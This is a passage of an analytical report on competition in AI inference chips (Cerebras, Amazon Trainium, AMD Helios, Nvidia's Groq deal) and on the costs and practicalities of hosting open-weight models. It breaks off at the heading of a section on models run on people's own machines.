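Groq was a small company when Nvidia licensed its technology for $20 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip*, a profile of Cerebras, puts Groq's projected 2025 revenue at about $500 million, so the deal was worth about 40 times a year's projected sales. Sacra treats the deal as effectively an acquisition, while insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI* (2026) describes a non-exclusive licence. A non-exclusive licence leaves Groq free to license its designs to another chipmaker, which would then have to compete with Nvidia's version.

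The Groq 3 LPU counts as an Nvidia product. Nvidia sells it in racks that work beside its own GPUs, so an operator who buys one gets faster answers but still has the same supplier. The chips Groq sold or rented out before the licence competed with Nvidia's, but there were too few to affect market shares. Groq's projected revenue comes to $125 million a quarter, whereas Nvidia (2026) reports $75.2 billion from data centres in the quarter to 26 April 2026.

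The loss to competition from Nvidia's deal with Groq looks larger considering how much Groq might have grown. Cerebras had almost the same revenue as Groq in 2025, $510 million, and within weeks of the deal it had an order from OpenAI worth at least $10 billion.

### Cerebras and its order from OpenAI

Before that order, Cerebras earned most of its revenue from two customers in Abu Dhabi. The technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence accounted for about 86 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. The rest came from smaller companies, government bodies and cloud customers.

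OpenAI's contract with Cerebras covers up to 750 megawatts of computing over three years. In January, insideHPC cited a Wall Street Journal report that valued it at $10 billion. By June, Cerebras (2026) valued a contract for the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion, so either the terms had changed or the first report was too low.

Cerebras had adjusted revenue of $230.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 70 per cent on a year earlier (CNA, 2026). All the growth came from cloud and other services, mainly computing that Cerebras provides on its own machines, where revenue more than tripled to $144.9 million. Hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $86 million, according to Zacks Equity Research's *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth* (2026).

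The work that Cerebras and its customers have announced is inference. OpenAI runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras' wafers at up to 750 tokens per second, and in August it previewed a faster service tier called Ultrafast. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing, lists inference first among the uses the company designed its chip for. Cerebras now leaves prefill, the processing of prompts, to AMD's GPUs, much as Amazon leaves it to other hardware in its paired system. Cerebras (2026) expects the combination with AMD's GPUs to raise throughput by up to five times.

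Agreements with three large cloud providers could bring Cerebras more customers. Cerebras expects its paired system to be available in the first quarter of 2027 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for calling models from many companies. Oracle will install the hardware in its own data centres and plans to open an inference service in summer 2027. Microsoft has also signed a cloud agreement, and Cerebras has promised details next year.

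Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, points out that Cerebras's order book grew only from $25 billion to $26 billion during the quarter, which does little to settle concerns that its deals are small. However, the total isn't evidence of the size of the Oracle and Microsoft deals, because it dates from 30 September, before either agreement, and excludes both, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026).

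OpenAI accounts for about three-quarters of Cerebras's order book if most of the $20 billion is still outstanding. Cerebras had two dominant customers in 2025 and now has one, although it still lists G42, the university and Amazon's cloud among its significant customers.

A shortage of data centres is now holding Cerebras back. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts that it lacked the capacity for a broad launch of Ultrafast. The company expects cloud revenue to stay roughly flat in the fourth quarter for the same reason, and *Cerebras Quartalszahlen* reports that it is behind schedule on OpenAI's contract. According to ServerNews, a delay of more than 90 days lets the parties cancel the affected part of an order. About 5 per cent of the value of Cerebras's contracts may be open to cancellation, or roughly $1.3 billion if that value refers to the order book, but nobody has cancelled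 yet.

Cerebras has secured about 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027. OpenAI's contract is for up to 750 megawatts, though it runs for longer. Unless Cerebras finds more space, its other cloud customers will have to share whatever capacity OpenAI doesn't use. Systems that Cerebras sells outright don't need this capacity, because the buyer provides the building. The company forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $310–330 million. If cloud revenue stayed flat, hardware sales would have to double to about $175 million to meet that forecast.

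The shortage also affects the supply half of proposition 2. Cerebras doesn't use HBM, TSMC's scarce advanced packaging or TSMC's most sought-after 3-nanometre production, so its wafers add to the world's supply of accelerators without taking packaging capacity from Nvidia. But they add to it only if they have a building and power, and Cerebras competes with everyone else for both. It plans to have more than 75 per cent of its capacity outside the United States in 2027.

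Culper Research, an investment firm that profits if Cerebras shares fall, claims that the company's wafers fail after about two years of use. If that were true, Cerebras would have to recover the cost of each system in less than half the five or six years that Amazon expects its chips to last.

### Trainium, rented now and for sale from late 2027

Amazon has so far offered Trainium only for rent through its cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon (2026) put revenue from its chips at an annual rate of more than $20 billion in the first quarter, which appears to include Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Customers had also committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium. Amazon mentions multiyear, multi-gigawatt agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a growing number of other companies such as Uber.

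These commitments left little capacity for new customers. Amazon said at the time that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that customers had taken nearly all of Trainium3, which had only begun shipping that year. They had also reserved much of Trainium4, about 18 months before its general release.

iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes who uses the installed chips: mainly Amazon itself and a few large customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Pinterest, Uber and the stock exchange operator Nasdaq are customers too. In 2025, Anthropic assigned dozens of developers, with help from Amazon's staff, to getting more than a million Trainium chips working. One software company gave up on the move despite similar help. Reactor, a start-up, needed several months to transfer one of its models and is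 waiting for more Trainium chips before it transfers anything else.

Trainium's workload is harder to classify than that of Cerebras's wafers. Amazon runs most of Bedrock's inference on Trainium, but the $225 billion of commitments is not broken down into inference and training. Anthropic and OpenAI do both, so counting the whole sum as inference business would be wrong.

Savings on inference are proportionally smaller than the difference in chip prices. iDNES.cz cites SemiAnalysis estimates of $20,000–25,000 for Amazon's Trainium3 and $53,000 for Nvidia's comparable GB200. Once the analysts include running costs and actual performance, Amazon's advantage shrinks to about 14 per cent. Moving a model to Trainium also takes engineers' time, so a small firm may spend more on the move than it saves.

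Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, intends to start selling Trainium for use in other companies' data centres in late 2027. iDNES.cz reports that Amazon will begin with complete systems, which its engineers are testing in other companies' buildings and with other makers' network equipment. Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes that Amazon has not published prices or a way to order.

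Jassy also explained why outside sales may stay small. TSMC allots each chip company a limited amount of production a year, so every Trainium that Amazon sells is one that it cannot rent out. Selling a chip brings in revenue at once, but renting it out through Amazon's cloud earns more in total over its working life of five or six years. Amazon plans to review the balance between sales and rentals, probably every year.

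Xie and colleagues are more optimistic. They note that Amazon moved its chip designers out of AWS in December 2025 into an organisation with its own profit and loss account, and argue that other chip sellers' large markups give Amazon room to undercut them. Both accounts can be right, because the separate organisation gives the designers a reason to look for outside buyers, but TSMC's allocation limits how many they can supply.

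Meanwhile, Amazon is buying more from Nvidia. Hardwareluxx reports that the two companies plan to install two million additional Nvidia GPUs in AWS in 2027 and 2028.

### AMD's Helios racks

AMD sells its accelerators outright, as Nvidia does. Its newest system is Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 of AMD's general-purpose processors. AMD began shipping the GPU in volume in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026). The first racks are running models at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

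AMD's data-centre revenue for the quarter was $8.55 billion, up 97 per cent on a year earlier. That figure includes server processors, so accelerator revenue was lower. The company expects its total revenue to rise from $13.4 billion to about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro also start delivering Helios.

Two contracts with AI developers should make AMD's business much larger. The Standard's *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026) describes an October 2025 agreement with OpenAI that should bring AMD tens of billions of dollars a year. The agreement also gives OpenAI the option to buy up to about 10 per cent of AMD. Sachin Katti, who leads computing strategy at OpenAI, expected the company to use Helios "at massive scale" from late 2026 and to speed up deployment through 2027. In July 2026, AMD also agreed to sell Anthropic up to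 2 gigawatts of its MI450 series chips from the first half of 2027 and to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

The Standard reports that AMD is trying to take business from Nvidia, especially in inference. But AMD does not report inference and training revenue separately, and it designed Helios for both. The day after AMD announced its investment in Anthropic, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company's Claude model had set up AMD's servers on its own over a weekend and that anyone could now "build real models" on them. Setting up servers is a much easier test of AMD's software than a long pretraining run across thousands of chips.

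### How Nvidia's share of inference can rise while its rivals grow

虎嗅网's figure of 74 per cent for Nvidia's share of inference chip sales comes originally from The Information, a technology news site. It covers the first quarter of 2026 and is eight percentage points higher than the previous figure. Nvidia's rivals can lose share and still sell more than before, because the market is growing fast.

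Suppose total sales were 100 a year earlier, of which Nvidia accounted for 66, and that Nvidia's inference sales then grew by 92 per cent, as its data-centre revenue did in that quarter.

| | A year earlier | First quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 66 | 127 | 92% |
| All others | 34 | 45 | 31% |
| Total | 100 | 171 | 71% |
| Nvidia's share | 66% | 74% | |

The rivals' sales grow by nearly a third in this example, and proposition 1 requires no more than that.

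But several rivals report much faster growth. Cerebras's adjusted revenue rose 92 per cent in the first quarter, Amazon's chip business more than doubled in a year, and AMD's data-centre revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter. If all of Nvidia's competitors had doubled their inference sales, Nvidia would have had to almost triple its own to gain eight points. That could happen without an unusual rise in its total sales, because the same GPU can train a model or run one. If the share of newly bought Nvidia GPUs used for inference rose from 40 per cent one year to 61 per cent the next, Nvidia's inference sales would nearly triple while its total data-centre revenue rose by 92 per cent.

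An estimate of inference sales therefore depends partly on how customers use general-purpose hardware. It can rise when a developer moves its GPUs from training to serving, even if no customer's choice between Nvidia and a rival has changed. Sales of a chip such as the LPU all count as inference sales, because the chip can run models but not train them.

How one counts the chips that a company makes for itself matters even more. Amazon's chip revenue is $20 billion a year, or $5 billion a quarter. Amazon calculates that it would be about $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, if the business sold each year's chips to AWS and others as they were produced. The first figure is lower because a rented chip brings in its revenue over several years. If the market consisted only of Amazon's chips and Nvidia's data-centre business, Amazon's share would be 6 per cent by the first method and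 14 per cent by the second.

Most of Google's TPUs go into its own data centres and never appear as sales, but it has begun selling complete TPU systems to selected customers. Hardwareluxx reports that the first revenue arrived in the second quarter of 2026 and that Google expects most of the money from these contracts in 2027. Sales figures for 2027 could therefore show Google gaining on Nvidia partly because it is selling TPUs that it would previously have kept in its own data centres.

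Epoch AI avoids this problem by counting computing power. It estimates that Nvidia accounted for 62.5 per cent of the computing power shipped between April and June 2026 and Google for 25.4 per cent, including chips that the big clouds make for themselves. These estimates cover training as well as inference, so they can't be used to check The Information's figure. Nvidia also tends to have a larger share in dollars than in computing power because its chips cost more. A GB200 at $53,000 counts for more than twice as much revenue as a Trainium3.

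Epoch AI's method also underrepresents specialised inference chips. Its data on who owns accelerators covers chips made by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not those made by Cerebras or Groq. Its unit, the H100-equivalent, is based on a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, a Groq 3 LPU counts for about half as much as a Trainium3, although it reads its memory about thirty times faster, and memory speed usually limits decode speed. Counting the tokens each make of chip produces would measure such designs more fairly, but operators rarely publish those counts.

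These measures fit a weaker form of proposition 1, in which rivals win a growing amount of inference work from customers who also buy more from Nvidia, but none shows rivals displacing Nvidia.

### Who gets the new capacity

Proposition 3 is that the benefit reaches more operators. The buyers named by suppliers and news reports fall into the groups below. Meta is listed as a developer, although it is also one of the five largest owners of computing capacity.

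| | Large AI developers | Large clouds | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | OpenAI | AWS, Microsoft, Oracle | G42, its partner university, Cognition, Lovable, Block, Figma, AlphaSense, GSK, CrowdStrike |
| Trainium | Anthropic, OpenAI | AWS | Uber, Pinterest, Nasdaq, Reactor |
| AMD | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle | Vultr, TensorWave |

The last column lists the most names but almost certainly represents the least capacity. OpenAI accounts for most of Cerebras's orders, Amazon and a few large customers use most of the installed Trainium chips, and the first five companies to run Helios are all large developers or cloud providers. OpenAI has contracts with all three suppliers, and Anthropic with two. Such developers benefit most directly from competition because they can compare offers and avoid depending on one chip.

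The contract terms also favour very large customers. AMD gave OpenAI an option on its shares and promised to invest in Anthropic. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. Cerebras gives its major customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price. It had $1.13 billion of customer warrants on its balance sheet at the end of June 2026, up from $152 million six months earlier. A supplier that gives customers shares with its chips is in effect lowering the price, and a hospital or start-up that wants one server cannot expect the same offer. These arrangements also make the orders weaker evidence that customers prefer the chips on their merits.

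Some of the smaller buyers may count towards proposition 3. Cognition and Lovable, which make AI tools for programmers, have signed agreements for capacity in Cerebras's cloud. They are operators if they load their own models. The design company Figma and the drugmaker GSK, which build on Cerebras's service, may well be only users.

AMD's hardware is the easiest to get outside the big clouds. Companies with their own data centres will be able to buy Helios from Dell and other server makers about a year before Amazon plans to sell Trainium. According to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026), the smaller clouds Vultr and TensorWave also run AMD hardware. Cerebras is also expanding its sales through neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware.

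Other operators could gain even if the largest developers bought every rival chip. If OpenAI runs some of its models on Cerebras's wafers, it needs fewer Nvidia GPUs for the same work, and others can buy or rent the GPUs it no longer needs. But this only works if OpenAI buys wafers in place of GPUs. If it wants every accelerator it can get, it will buy both and free up no GPUs for others.

For now, the evidence suggests that buyers are using rival chips to add capacity rather than to replace Nvidia. insideHPC attributes OpenAI's Cerebras deal to a continuing shortage of computing power. Anthropic has agreed large purchases from Google, Amazon and AMD, and is building a team to design its own chips. AWS is adding Nvidia GPUs alongside Trainium. Smaller operators will probably see little indirect benefit until the shortage eases.

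### Owning chips and renting them

Epoch AI found that five companies' share of computing capacity rose from 63 to 71 per cent over 2024 and 2025. Rival chips became more common in the same two years, so this seems to be evidence against proposition 3. Two of the five companies, Amazon and Google, design the rival chips that provide most non-Nvidia computing power, so the spread of those chips may have added to the concentration of ownership.

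The share of capacity held by owners outside the five fell from 37 to 29 per cent, but the amount they held still grew if the world total rose by more than about 28 per cent. It almost certainly did, given how fast Nvidia's sales were growing. These owners range from governments to other AI developers, so their share does not measure how much capacity small operators have.

More importantly, operators can rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, yet they run some of the most heavily used models. Oracle and Microsoft rent out much of what they own. The five companies' share could even rise while access widened, if cloud companies bought chips that small firms could not afford and rented them out by the hour.

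This reply is right that we can't infer who has access to the chips from who owns them, but it does not show that access has widened. We would need to know who rents the capacity, and the cloud providers do not publish a breakdown by customer. The information they do publish points mostly to long reservations by large customers. When Anthropic and OpenAI reserve capacity years ahead, a small company can rent only what remains, and Amazon said in the spring that almost no Trainium3 capacity remained.

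Bedrock reaches far more organisations. Amazon says that more than 125,000 customers use it, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets* (2026) reports that the number of tokens it processed rose almost seventeenfold in a year. Most of its inference runs on Trainium, one of the rival chips. Customers mostly send prompts to models that Amazon hosts, so they choose the model while Amazon chooses the hardware and controls its capacity. Bedrock's growth is therefore strong evidence that rival chips have helped to increase the use of AI, but it does little to show that more organisations are operating AI systems themselves.

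An owner that rents out its chips also controls how much capacity reaches the market. Amazon can keep its chips for Bedrock, rent them to Anthropic or, from late 2027, sell them to a company with its own data centre. Selling gives the customer the most independence, because it can run any model it likes for the life of the machine, but Jassy says selling earns Amazon the least over that time.

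## What it takes to host a strong open-weight model

A company needs little more than an account to call a model on Bedrock, but an operator hosting its own copy needs the weights, a licence that covers the intended use, enough memory, software that supports both the model and the chip, steady demand, and staff. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, and GLM-5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, illustrate these requirements.

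### Weights and the right to use them

Anyone can download Ergo's weights from Hugging Face. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes a licence that lets people run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026), citing the technology news site The Decoder, adds that the licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. A bank above that size can still run Ergo for its own staff, but the hosting companies best placed to undercut Bedrock may need Amazon's permission to sell Ergo by the token.

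Amazon also indemnifies Bedrock customers against claims that Ergo's output infringes copyright, a protection that operators don't get.

The main legal worry for an American operator hosting GLM-5.3 is future regulation. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive applications unless they have independently evaluated safeguards. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI unit, says this uncertainty makes customers want American open-weight models, but he has a commercial interest in saying so because Amazon now offers one. Downloaded weights keep working even if the developer withdraws the model, but a new law could still forbid their use.

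### Memory, software and staff

At exactly 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up 372 GB and Ergo 550 GB. Nvidia's GB300 has 288 GB of memory per GPU, so two GPUs can hold either model at that size. Ergo's published 4-bit version is somewhat larger and needs three. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs at least 1.4 TB, which nearly fills five GPUs.

An operator also needs memory for users' KV caches. Eight GB300 GPUs have 2.3 TB, and loading Ergo takes 550 GB, which leaves about 1.75 TB. If each long coding session needs 13 GB, as with the hypothetical model used earlier, that is enough for roughly 135 sessions at once. Eight GPUs with 192 GB each would have room for about 75.

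Extra memory can be worth paying for. SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 systems on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The GB300 has 50 per cent more memory per GPU, which let it divide prefill and decode more efficiently. In the middle of the speed range, it did 2.31 times as much work per dollar, even though each GPU cost about 20 per cent more.

The programs that supported Ergo at launch, vLLM and SGLang, are free. Xie and colleagues call the model's architecture very conservative, with nothing new since DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025. That should make Ergo easier to add to existing software than a model with a new kind of attention.

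Faster software often supports fewer models. TileRT, a program for Nvidia GPUs, compiles all of decode into one continuous job instead of launching thousands of small ones. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that it gave a single user 340 tokens per second on eight B200 GPUs, whereas the fastest conventional set-up, on a GB300 system, reached 181. But the tested version served only one request at a time on those eight GPUs and supported only a few models. If a developer changes a model's attention mechanism or expert routing, engineers must redo much of the work.

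Even with standard software, somebody has to install new versions, watch for faults, test the answers and replace the model when a better one appears. Moving to an unfamiliar chip adds work. Reactor needed several months to transfer one model to Trainium. A large hosting company spreads this work over thousands of customers, while a hospital with one server has to do all of it for itself.

### The cost of a million tokens

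An operator can estimate its hardware cost from the hourly cost of a GPU and the number of tokens it processes:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per GPU × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of possible throughput that the operator uses. An idle GPU costs nearly as much as a busy one, so halving utilisation nearly doubles the cost of each token.

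Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, gives SemiAnalysis' estimate that a very large buyer pays $2.31 per hour to own and run one GB300 GPU. For throughput, SemiAnalysis describes a configuration that handled about 5,900 tokens per second per GPU when each user received 25 tokens per second. When each user received 260, in smaller batches, throughput fell to about 200. Combining the GB300's cost with these two throughputs gives the following illustration:

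| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens at 25 tokens/s per user | Cost per million tokens at 260 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.11 | $3.21 |
| 60% | $0.18 | $5.35 |
| 25% | $0.44 | $12.83 |
| 5% | $2.18 | $64.17 |

A server that is fully busy during a 40-hour working week and idle otherwise has a utilisation of 24 per cent. A hosting company with customers in many time zones can achieve much higher utilisation.

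This calculation uses a very large owner's hourly cost, but a small operator who rents also pays for the owner's profit. At a hypothetical rent of $4.62 per hour, twice the ownership cost, every figure in the table doubles.

Hosting a model saves money only if buying the same tokens elsewhere would cost more. Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. In SemiAnalysis' sample of real coding sessions, the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, which would cost 14.3 cents on Bedrock. Eight GB300 GPUs cost a very large owner about $444 a day, which is roughly what Bedrock would charge for 3,100 such requests. Thirty-one programmers would make that many requests a day if each programmer's agents made 100.

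An engineer who costs $200,000 a year adds about $550 a day, more than the server itself costs. The operator then needs 6,900 requests a day to break even, and more if it rents its GPUs or if the alternative service charges less for repeated context. Many medium-sized companies could reach this level if most of their programmers used coding agents, but a small clinic that summarises a few hundred letters a day could not. A clinic might still run its own model for other reasons, such as keeping patients' records in the building, but probably not to save money.

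### What InferenceX measures

InferenceX is SemiAnalysis' public benchmark for comparing chips that run the same open-weight models. Its newest test, AgentX, is the replay of coding-agent sessions mentioned earlier. According to Faisal, the first dataset came from 393 sessions that users of Anthropic's Claude Code shared, and the model started helper agents in about 44 per cent of them.

Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November 2026, and Chen and colleagues published their study of them two days later. The test ran GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which are the same size, in a 4-bit format on vLLM. It compared tokens per dollar at different speeds, each defined as the speed that nine in ten users reach or exceed. The second column below comes from Faisal's report. The third multiplies it by the ratio of the chips' hourly costs, $1.05 for Trainium3 and $2.31 for the GB300, to calculate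 how much work each chip did.

| Tokens per second per user | Trainium3's tokens per dollar, relative to GB300 | Implied tokens per chip, relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Trainium3 and the GB300 perform about equally per chip, so nearly all of Trainium3's advantage comes from its lower estimated cost. Trainium3 performs this well despite having only about 60 per cent of the GB300's memory bandwidth and 17 per cent of its 4-bit arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis attributes the result to the way Amazon spreads a model's experts over many chips.

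The cost advantage belongs to Amazon, which owns the chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cloud company pays $1.05 per hour, which is not what it charges customers. The advantage is far larger than the 14 per cent over Nvidia's GB200 in the estimates that iDNES.cz cited, so it probably depends heavily on the workload and software. SemiAnalysis calls the results an "official preview" that may still change.

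EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that nine in ten requests received their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300. At 250 tokens per second on either chip, the 444 tokens of a median answer take another 1.8 seconds. A user could therefore wait 6.3 seconds for the complete answer on Trainium3, compared with 3.6 seconds on the GB300.

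Results for AMD's MI355X vary even more. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis measured it as 40 per cent cheaper per token than Nvidia's B200 when running GLM-5 in an 8-bit format on a single server with SGLang, with 8,192 input and 1,024 output tokens per request. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* found Nvidia's chips up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's when running GLM-5.3 on coding sessions at 150 tokens per second per user. The gap would have remained even if the AMD chips had been free, presumably because the operator would still pay for electricity, networking and data-centre space.

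Those runs used SGLang. When the MI355X ran the same model on ATOM, AMD's own serving program, it did more work per dollar than the GB300 over part of the speed range, according to a companion article to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*. The article used a different measure of speed, which includes the wait for the first token, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But the change of software plainly made a large difference to how the chips compared. An operator may save money with AMD if its engineers can install and tune ATOM, but may lose money if it depends on SGLang.

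The ranking also changes from model to model. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* compares other chips with the B200 in coding sessions at 50 tokens per second per user:

| Model | AMD MI355X | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 138% more expensive | 54% more expensive |
| Kimi K3 | 40% cheaper | 63% cheaper |
| Qwen3.5 | 66% cheaper | no result |

The Qwen3.5 comparison gives AMD's chip an advantage, because that chip ran the model in a 4-bit format while the B200 used 8 bits. Both chips used 4 bits for Kimi K3. AMD's chip can therefore be a good choice for one leading Chinese model and a poor one for another.

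Some chips cannot serve a strong open-weight model at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* includes results at 200 tokens per second per user. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the MI355X could not reach that speed on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the B300 could at $1.41 per million tokens. In coding sessions, no chip with a result on that page reached that speed on either DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3.

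Operators short of electricity have another reason to prefer Nvidia. According to figures from SemiAnalysis, the GB300 processed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens per megawatt as the MI355X on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 with 8,000-token prompts.

### How much rival chips have lowered prices

A cheaper chip lowers prices only if its owner passes on the saving. An article on a Russian technology site, *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026), reports SemiAnalysis' estimates for a host that charges Z.ai's published price for GLM-5.3. If the host rented the chips for three years and used them at 60 per cent of capacity, its margin would be 73.5 per cent of revenue on Trainium3 and 53 per cent on the GB300.

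These margins limit how far the price can fall. If competition forced the Trainium3 host down to a 53 per cent margin, its price could fall by about 44 per cent. Without that competition, users would pay the same and the host would keep the difference.

Nvidia's newer chips offer a similar or larger saving. By Nvidia's own numbers, Vera Rubin processes 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Combined with Trainium3's lead over the GB300, that would make Vera Rubin six or seven times as cost-efficient as the GB300. Goldstuck reports a gain of only two and a half times, probably because the workloads differ. Even with the smaller gain, prices would probably have kept falling without Trainium3, though Nvidia might have charged more for Vera Rubin if it had no competitors.

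Software has produced large gains on hardware that operators already own. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, describe yearly jumps in performance from new chips, with continuous software improvements in between. SemiAnalysis has separated the hardware and software gains for one model, GLM-5. The move to Nvidia's Blackwell generation raised work per dollar by about 1.2 times at the peak, while a 4-bit version of the model and better software added another 2.4 to 3 times. These gains partly overlap, since the 4-bit version is faster partly because Blackwell can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers.

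Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT, software that speeds up GPUs, to sell faster versions of their models from GPUs they already had. SemiAnalysis argues that this is valuable to a host because it can move GPUs between fast and ordinary service within hours as demand changes. A host that buys special decode chips has to guess how much demand there will be for fast service when it places the order. If it guesses wrong, it has either idle machines or customers it can't serve. Software like TileRT therefore competes with Cerebras and with Nvidia's own LPUs, although SRAM-based chips can still reach speeds that GPUs cannot.

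Switching from DeepSeek's V4 Pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash may save an operator more than switching from Nvidia's GB300 to Trainium3, if Flash can handle the task. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash has 552 billion. At 50 tokens per second on Nvidia's B300, in a 4-bit format, Flash costs a little over a third as much to run as V4 Pro. Software may account for part of the difference, because Flash ran on vLLM and V4 Pro on SGLang. Kimi K3 costs about nine times as much as V4 Pro on the same chip.

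Of the possible causes of low prices, subsidy is the hardest to measure. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, note that DeepSeek reportedly serves its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, at prices well below those of comparable models served in the United States. They could not tell whether the low prices come from cheap chips, the efficiency of one company controlling more of the process, or subsidised capacity. Amazon made a profit of $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it could sell Ergo below cost for years to attract customers to its cloud.

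Rival chips can clearly lower a host's costs, by about half in Trainium3's best-documented case. The evidence that they lower token prices is weaker, because hosts seldom disclose which chip served a request. Outsiders therefore cannot compare token prices on Trainium with those on Nvidia GPUs.

Cheaper tokens also don't necessarily make a finished task cheaper. Epoch AI has tracked steep falls in token prices, but the number of tokens per task has been rising. The older InferenceX test used about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request, which would cost 1.1 cents at Ergo's prices. The median coding request costs 13 times as much because the agent sends its accumulated context with every request. At that rate, a bug fix that takes 100 requests costs $14.30. If token prices halve but a more thorough agent makes 300 requests, the fix costs $21.45.

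Reusing stored context can bring this down considerably. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server could in theory reuse up to 99.2 per cent of the input in a median AgentX request, because most of it repeats earlier messages. Reuse requires routing software, such as Nvidia's Dynamo, and memory to hold the old KV caches. Large hosts are better equipped for this than a company with one server.

### Who hosts the models, and on which chips

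Suppliers and researchers name several independent companies among the hosts, but most of those companies use Nvidia hardware. *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, a post by Eassa on Nvidia's blog, lists Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI and Together AI as users of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Host | Relation to the models | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Baseten, DeepInfra, Fireworks AI, Together AI | Host other developers' models | Nvidia Blackwell |
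| Amazon Bedrock | Hosts Ergo and Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI | Trainium3 for Ergo |
| Cerebras | Hosts other developers' models | Its own wafers |
| Z.ai, Xiaomi | Host their own models | Nvidia GPUs for their fast versions |
| DeepSeek | Hosts its own models | Reportedly Huawei Ascend 950 for V4 |

So at least six companies host models they did not develop. The four specialist hosts may also use other chips, since Nvidia has no reason to advertise them. Even so, the list gives little support to the idea that rival chips created the independent hosts. Open weights and free serving software allowed these companies to enter the market, and at least four did so with Nvidia's help. The companies in the table that use rival chips either designed those chips or, in DeepSeek's case, have limited access to Nvidia's.

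Hosts offering the same model should compete on price, but they also differ greatly in quality. Ríos and colleagues cite Epoch AI's tests of GLM-4.6, an earlier Z.ai model, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model's accuracy ranged from roughly 0 to 85 per cent, depending on the provider.

Differences between chips explain only part of such a range. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Each kind of chip orders its additions differently, and the discrepancies grow through the model's layers. Ríos and colleagues cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 9 per cent and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens, partly because of the hardware.

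GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. A provider that scores near zero is probably cutting answers short, returning errors or formatting the prompt incorrectly. A competent operator can find these mistakes in the service by running a few hundred test questions before opening it to users.

The same variation makes cheap hosting harder to judge. A host can lower its costs by using fewer bits per weight or by limiting the length of answers, and customers may notice only that the model seems worse than its published scores suggest. Some of the price differences between hosts may therefore reflect differences in quality. An operator that runs its own model can choose these settings itself.

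### Models on people's own machines

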